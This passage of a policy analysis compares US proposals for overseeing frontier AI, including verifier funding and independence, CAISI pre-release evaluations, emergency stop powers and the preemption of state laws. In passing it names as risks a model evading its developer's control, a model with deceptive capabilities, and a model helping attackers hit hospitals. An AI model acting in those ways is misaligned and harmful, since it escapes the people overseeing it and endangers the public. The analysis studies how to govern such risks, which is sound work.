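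Few judges know how to assess whether a model can evade its developer's control, and with only 72 hours, they would depend heavily on the government's experts. The developer would know the most about its model but would also have the strongest interest in the outcome. An independent evaluator who had already tested the model would be useful to the court.

### Who tests, and who pays the tester

Only a "very large" developer would have to hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. A developer is very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A developer with $4 billion in revenue could train an equally capable model without hiring a verifier. The Secretary could still stop that model, but would have to learn of the danger some other way, such as from an incident report.

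The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge the response. The bill penalises a developer that denies the verifier access or fails to file the reports. It lists no penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, so outside an emergency the verifier could influence the developer's decisions but not veto them.

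The verifier's independence is also uncertain, since the developer chooses it and the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. But a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate solution, so a verifier that depends on its licence would have good reason to report safety problems.

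Anthropic's draft, too, would let developers pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest bribery, but an evaluator could still go easy on a developer in the hope of keeping the contract.

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise a similar objection to an AI body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

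Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States. The article does not specify whether a developer would also have to pass the tests, which would turn them into an approval requirement.

A body of this kind could report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The SEC knows how to oversee an industry body but has no particular expertise in biological weapons. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also point out that FINRA has never had to handle findings that were national secrets. An AI body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies.

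Under the proposed solution, neutral funders would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while companies could help fund shared testing equipment. This would keep companies from buying influence over the standards but still make them bear some of the cost.

In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the FINRA-style proposal that the White House was reviewing. The White House had not announced a final decision when the CFR article appeared. The later task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, may also let the industry set up a standards body. A public agency would have to be able to reconsider any such body's refusals, because the Constitution limits the power of private bodies to make such decisions.

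ARI would have government employees do the testing from the start. Private verifiers could join them only after the government certified that enough qualified ones existed, and only to check whether a developer was following its safety plan. The government itself would always judge whether the plan was good enough. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, which would make it easier to notice if the developer had chosen a lenient one.

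Developers' fees would go through a fund the regulator controls, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from any one company. ARI would protect verifiers from lawsuits only while the government was examining the same risks. These rules address the conflict of interest much better than the House bill does, but they require a large, expert public staff.

The House bill does little to create such a staff. A summary of the earlier draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and special powers to hire technical experts at higher pay. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the work to the new Under Secretary without authorising a budget, and it allows fees only to cover running a register of large developers.

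The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety plans, for verifiers and for deciding which model changes count as substantial. Developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first suitable one. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the first verifier got its licence nine months later, verifiers might not start work until autumn 2028. During that time, the Secretary could stop models but would have few independent warnings about which ones to stop.

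### An evaluation that can't block a release

OpenAI proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

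OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. Publicity can be a strong incentive too, because a company would struggle to sell a model after announcing that the government had found the model could help build a biological weapon. An evaluator without a veto also can't keep out a company the president dislikes.

In a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But Khan considers the design weakest against the worst risks, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

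The deadline makes this worse when CAISI is busy. Suppose the law allows 30 days for an evaluation, and CAISI has two teams that each need all 30 to evaluate one model. If developers submit four models at once, CAISI can evaluate only two in time, and the others can go on sale unexamined. Google's run of four frontier models this autumn shows how easily such a queue could form.

Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, or funding it based on how many models it has to test. CAISI might struggle to attract the experts it needs even with the $100 million a year in the earlier House draft, which is ten times its current budget.

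OpenAI's blueprint contains one stronger incentive, which is to bar federal agencies from using a frontier system on government computers until it has gone through a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI ran late, the developer could sell to the public but might still have to wait before selling to the government. Usually the same rule covers both decisions when a regulator doesn't respond, but this proposal separates them. The government could adopt the restriction for its own purchases without controlling anyone else's.

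### One decider or several

With a single decider, a developer knows whom to ask, the public knows whom to blame, and two agencies can't delay an urgent order by arguing about it. If a model is helping attackers break into hospitals, people could die while Commerce and the Treasury debate jurisdiction.

An exclusive clause also protects developers from an administration that looks for any agency power it can use against them. When more agencies can stop a model, a president who can dismiss most of their heads can make more threats.

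But an exclusive clause makes the single decider's mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of 100 models, a second veto was worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe release was more than about five times the benefit of a safe one. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people could easily meet that condition. The FRONTIER Act therefore removes the second check for the dangers where it could be most valuable.

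That check is most useful if the second body has its own information, as the NSA might about a foreign cyberattack, and least useful if a president uses the check to punish a company.

The FRONTIER Act would give several officials access to verifiers' reports but allow only one person to issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary would receive the reports, the attorney general could obtain them, and state attorneys general could ask for them. A developer would therefore find it hard to hide a problem from all of these officials.

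This helps against capture only if someone can make the Secretary act. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the Secretary may be reluctant to stop a leading company's best product. The Secretary must justify an order in writing but can ignore a verifier's warning without giving reasons. An administration could therefore favour one developer by ignoring warnings about its models while stopping a competitor's.

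Congress could reduce this risk and still keep a single decision-maker by letting the NSA, a sectoral regulator or a verifier require the Secretary to issue a written decision within a few days and send Congress a copy. The Secretary would remain responsible, and there would be a record of any refusal to act. The EU's AI Office has a similar duty to answer national authorities, but it has four months to do so, which would be far too long in an emergency.

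A commission can also combine several judgements. Sunstein suggests five members with a chair, because a group is more deliberative and brings in more perspectives. If each member had the error rates from the example and made independent mistakes, a majority would pass about 6% of unsafe models, compared with 20% for one person, and reject less than 1% of safe ones, compared with 10%.

Real commissioners would do less well because they would rely on the same staff and reports. They might still catch a weak argument or resist a demand to help a favoured company. A commission also takes longer to decide than one official, so the statute might need to let the chair issue a temporary emergency order that the full commission then confirms or cancels.

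In some cases, Sunstein would have the commission consult the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of State and the director of the White House budget office, so that it could hear about military or economic effects without giving those officials a veto. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies and whether it should accept money from them, and calls the whole list tentative.

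In principle, Sunstein would make the commission independent of the president, but since *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't do that. The president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce it. A new expert agency of the kind Ramzanali and Lenhart favour would face the same difficulty, though it could bring scarce experts together and give them time to learn.

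### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the sponsors want to override. The bill would also prevent a state from requiring its own safety certificate before a developer releases a frontier model. States could still regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce some of the federal rules.

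One set of rules would simplify compliance, and a developer can't easily release a different model in each state. But California's law is already in force, while the federal system would have to be built. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers up to a year to publish their federal safety plans, but its override of state law has no similar delay. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its requirement months before the federal one took effect.

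Khan makes the same objection to OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint calls for Congress to override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but some of its most important parts depend on tests that nobody has developed yet. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule is working.

The Great American AI Act would have overridden more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, including any that specifically targeted the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. A temporary override gives Congress a reason to check whether the federal system is working, although developers may find it harder to plan around.

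ARI would let states set stricter requirements. A developer that met the federal rules would be excused from a state rule only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could then respond if a federal regulator became too lenient, but developers might again have to follow several sets of rules. ARI would also end the whole federal system after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

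Anthropic has partly taken both sides of this argument. In June it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Its October draft would override certain state laws, including some in California. If Bullock is right that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, states would give up their powers in exchange for a federal stop power that the government could seldom use.

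### Drafts by the companies they would regulate

OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind all want to help design the system that would regulate them. They know things legislators need to know, such as how long a thorough test takes and which changes to a model are likely to matter. Anthropic has also been subject to an unexplained government order, so it has a motive to demand a judge and understands well why one might be useful.

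Even so, none of the company designs in the table clearly lets an official stop a model immediately, whereas the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both do. This difference is a reason for Congress to ask people who are financially independent of AI companies to examine the companies' arguments about delay and misuse of power, though it doesn't prove those arguments wrong.

The companies' influence could be even greater after a law passes. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure also defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law could come to depend on standards shaped by industry. Khan would still let companies contribute, but would require published methods and independent checks, and let the public body decide the final text.
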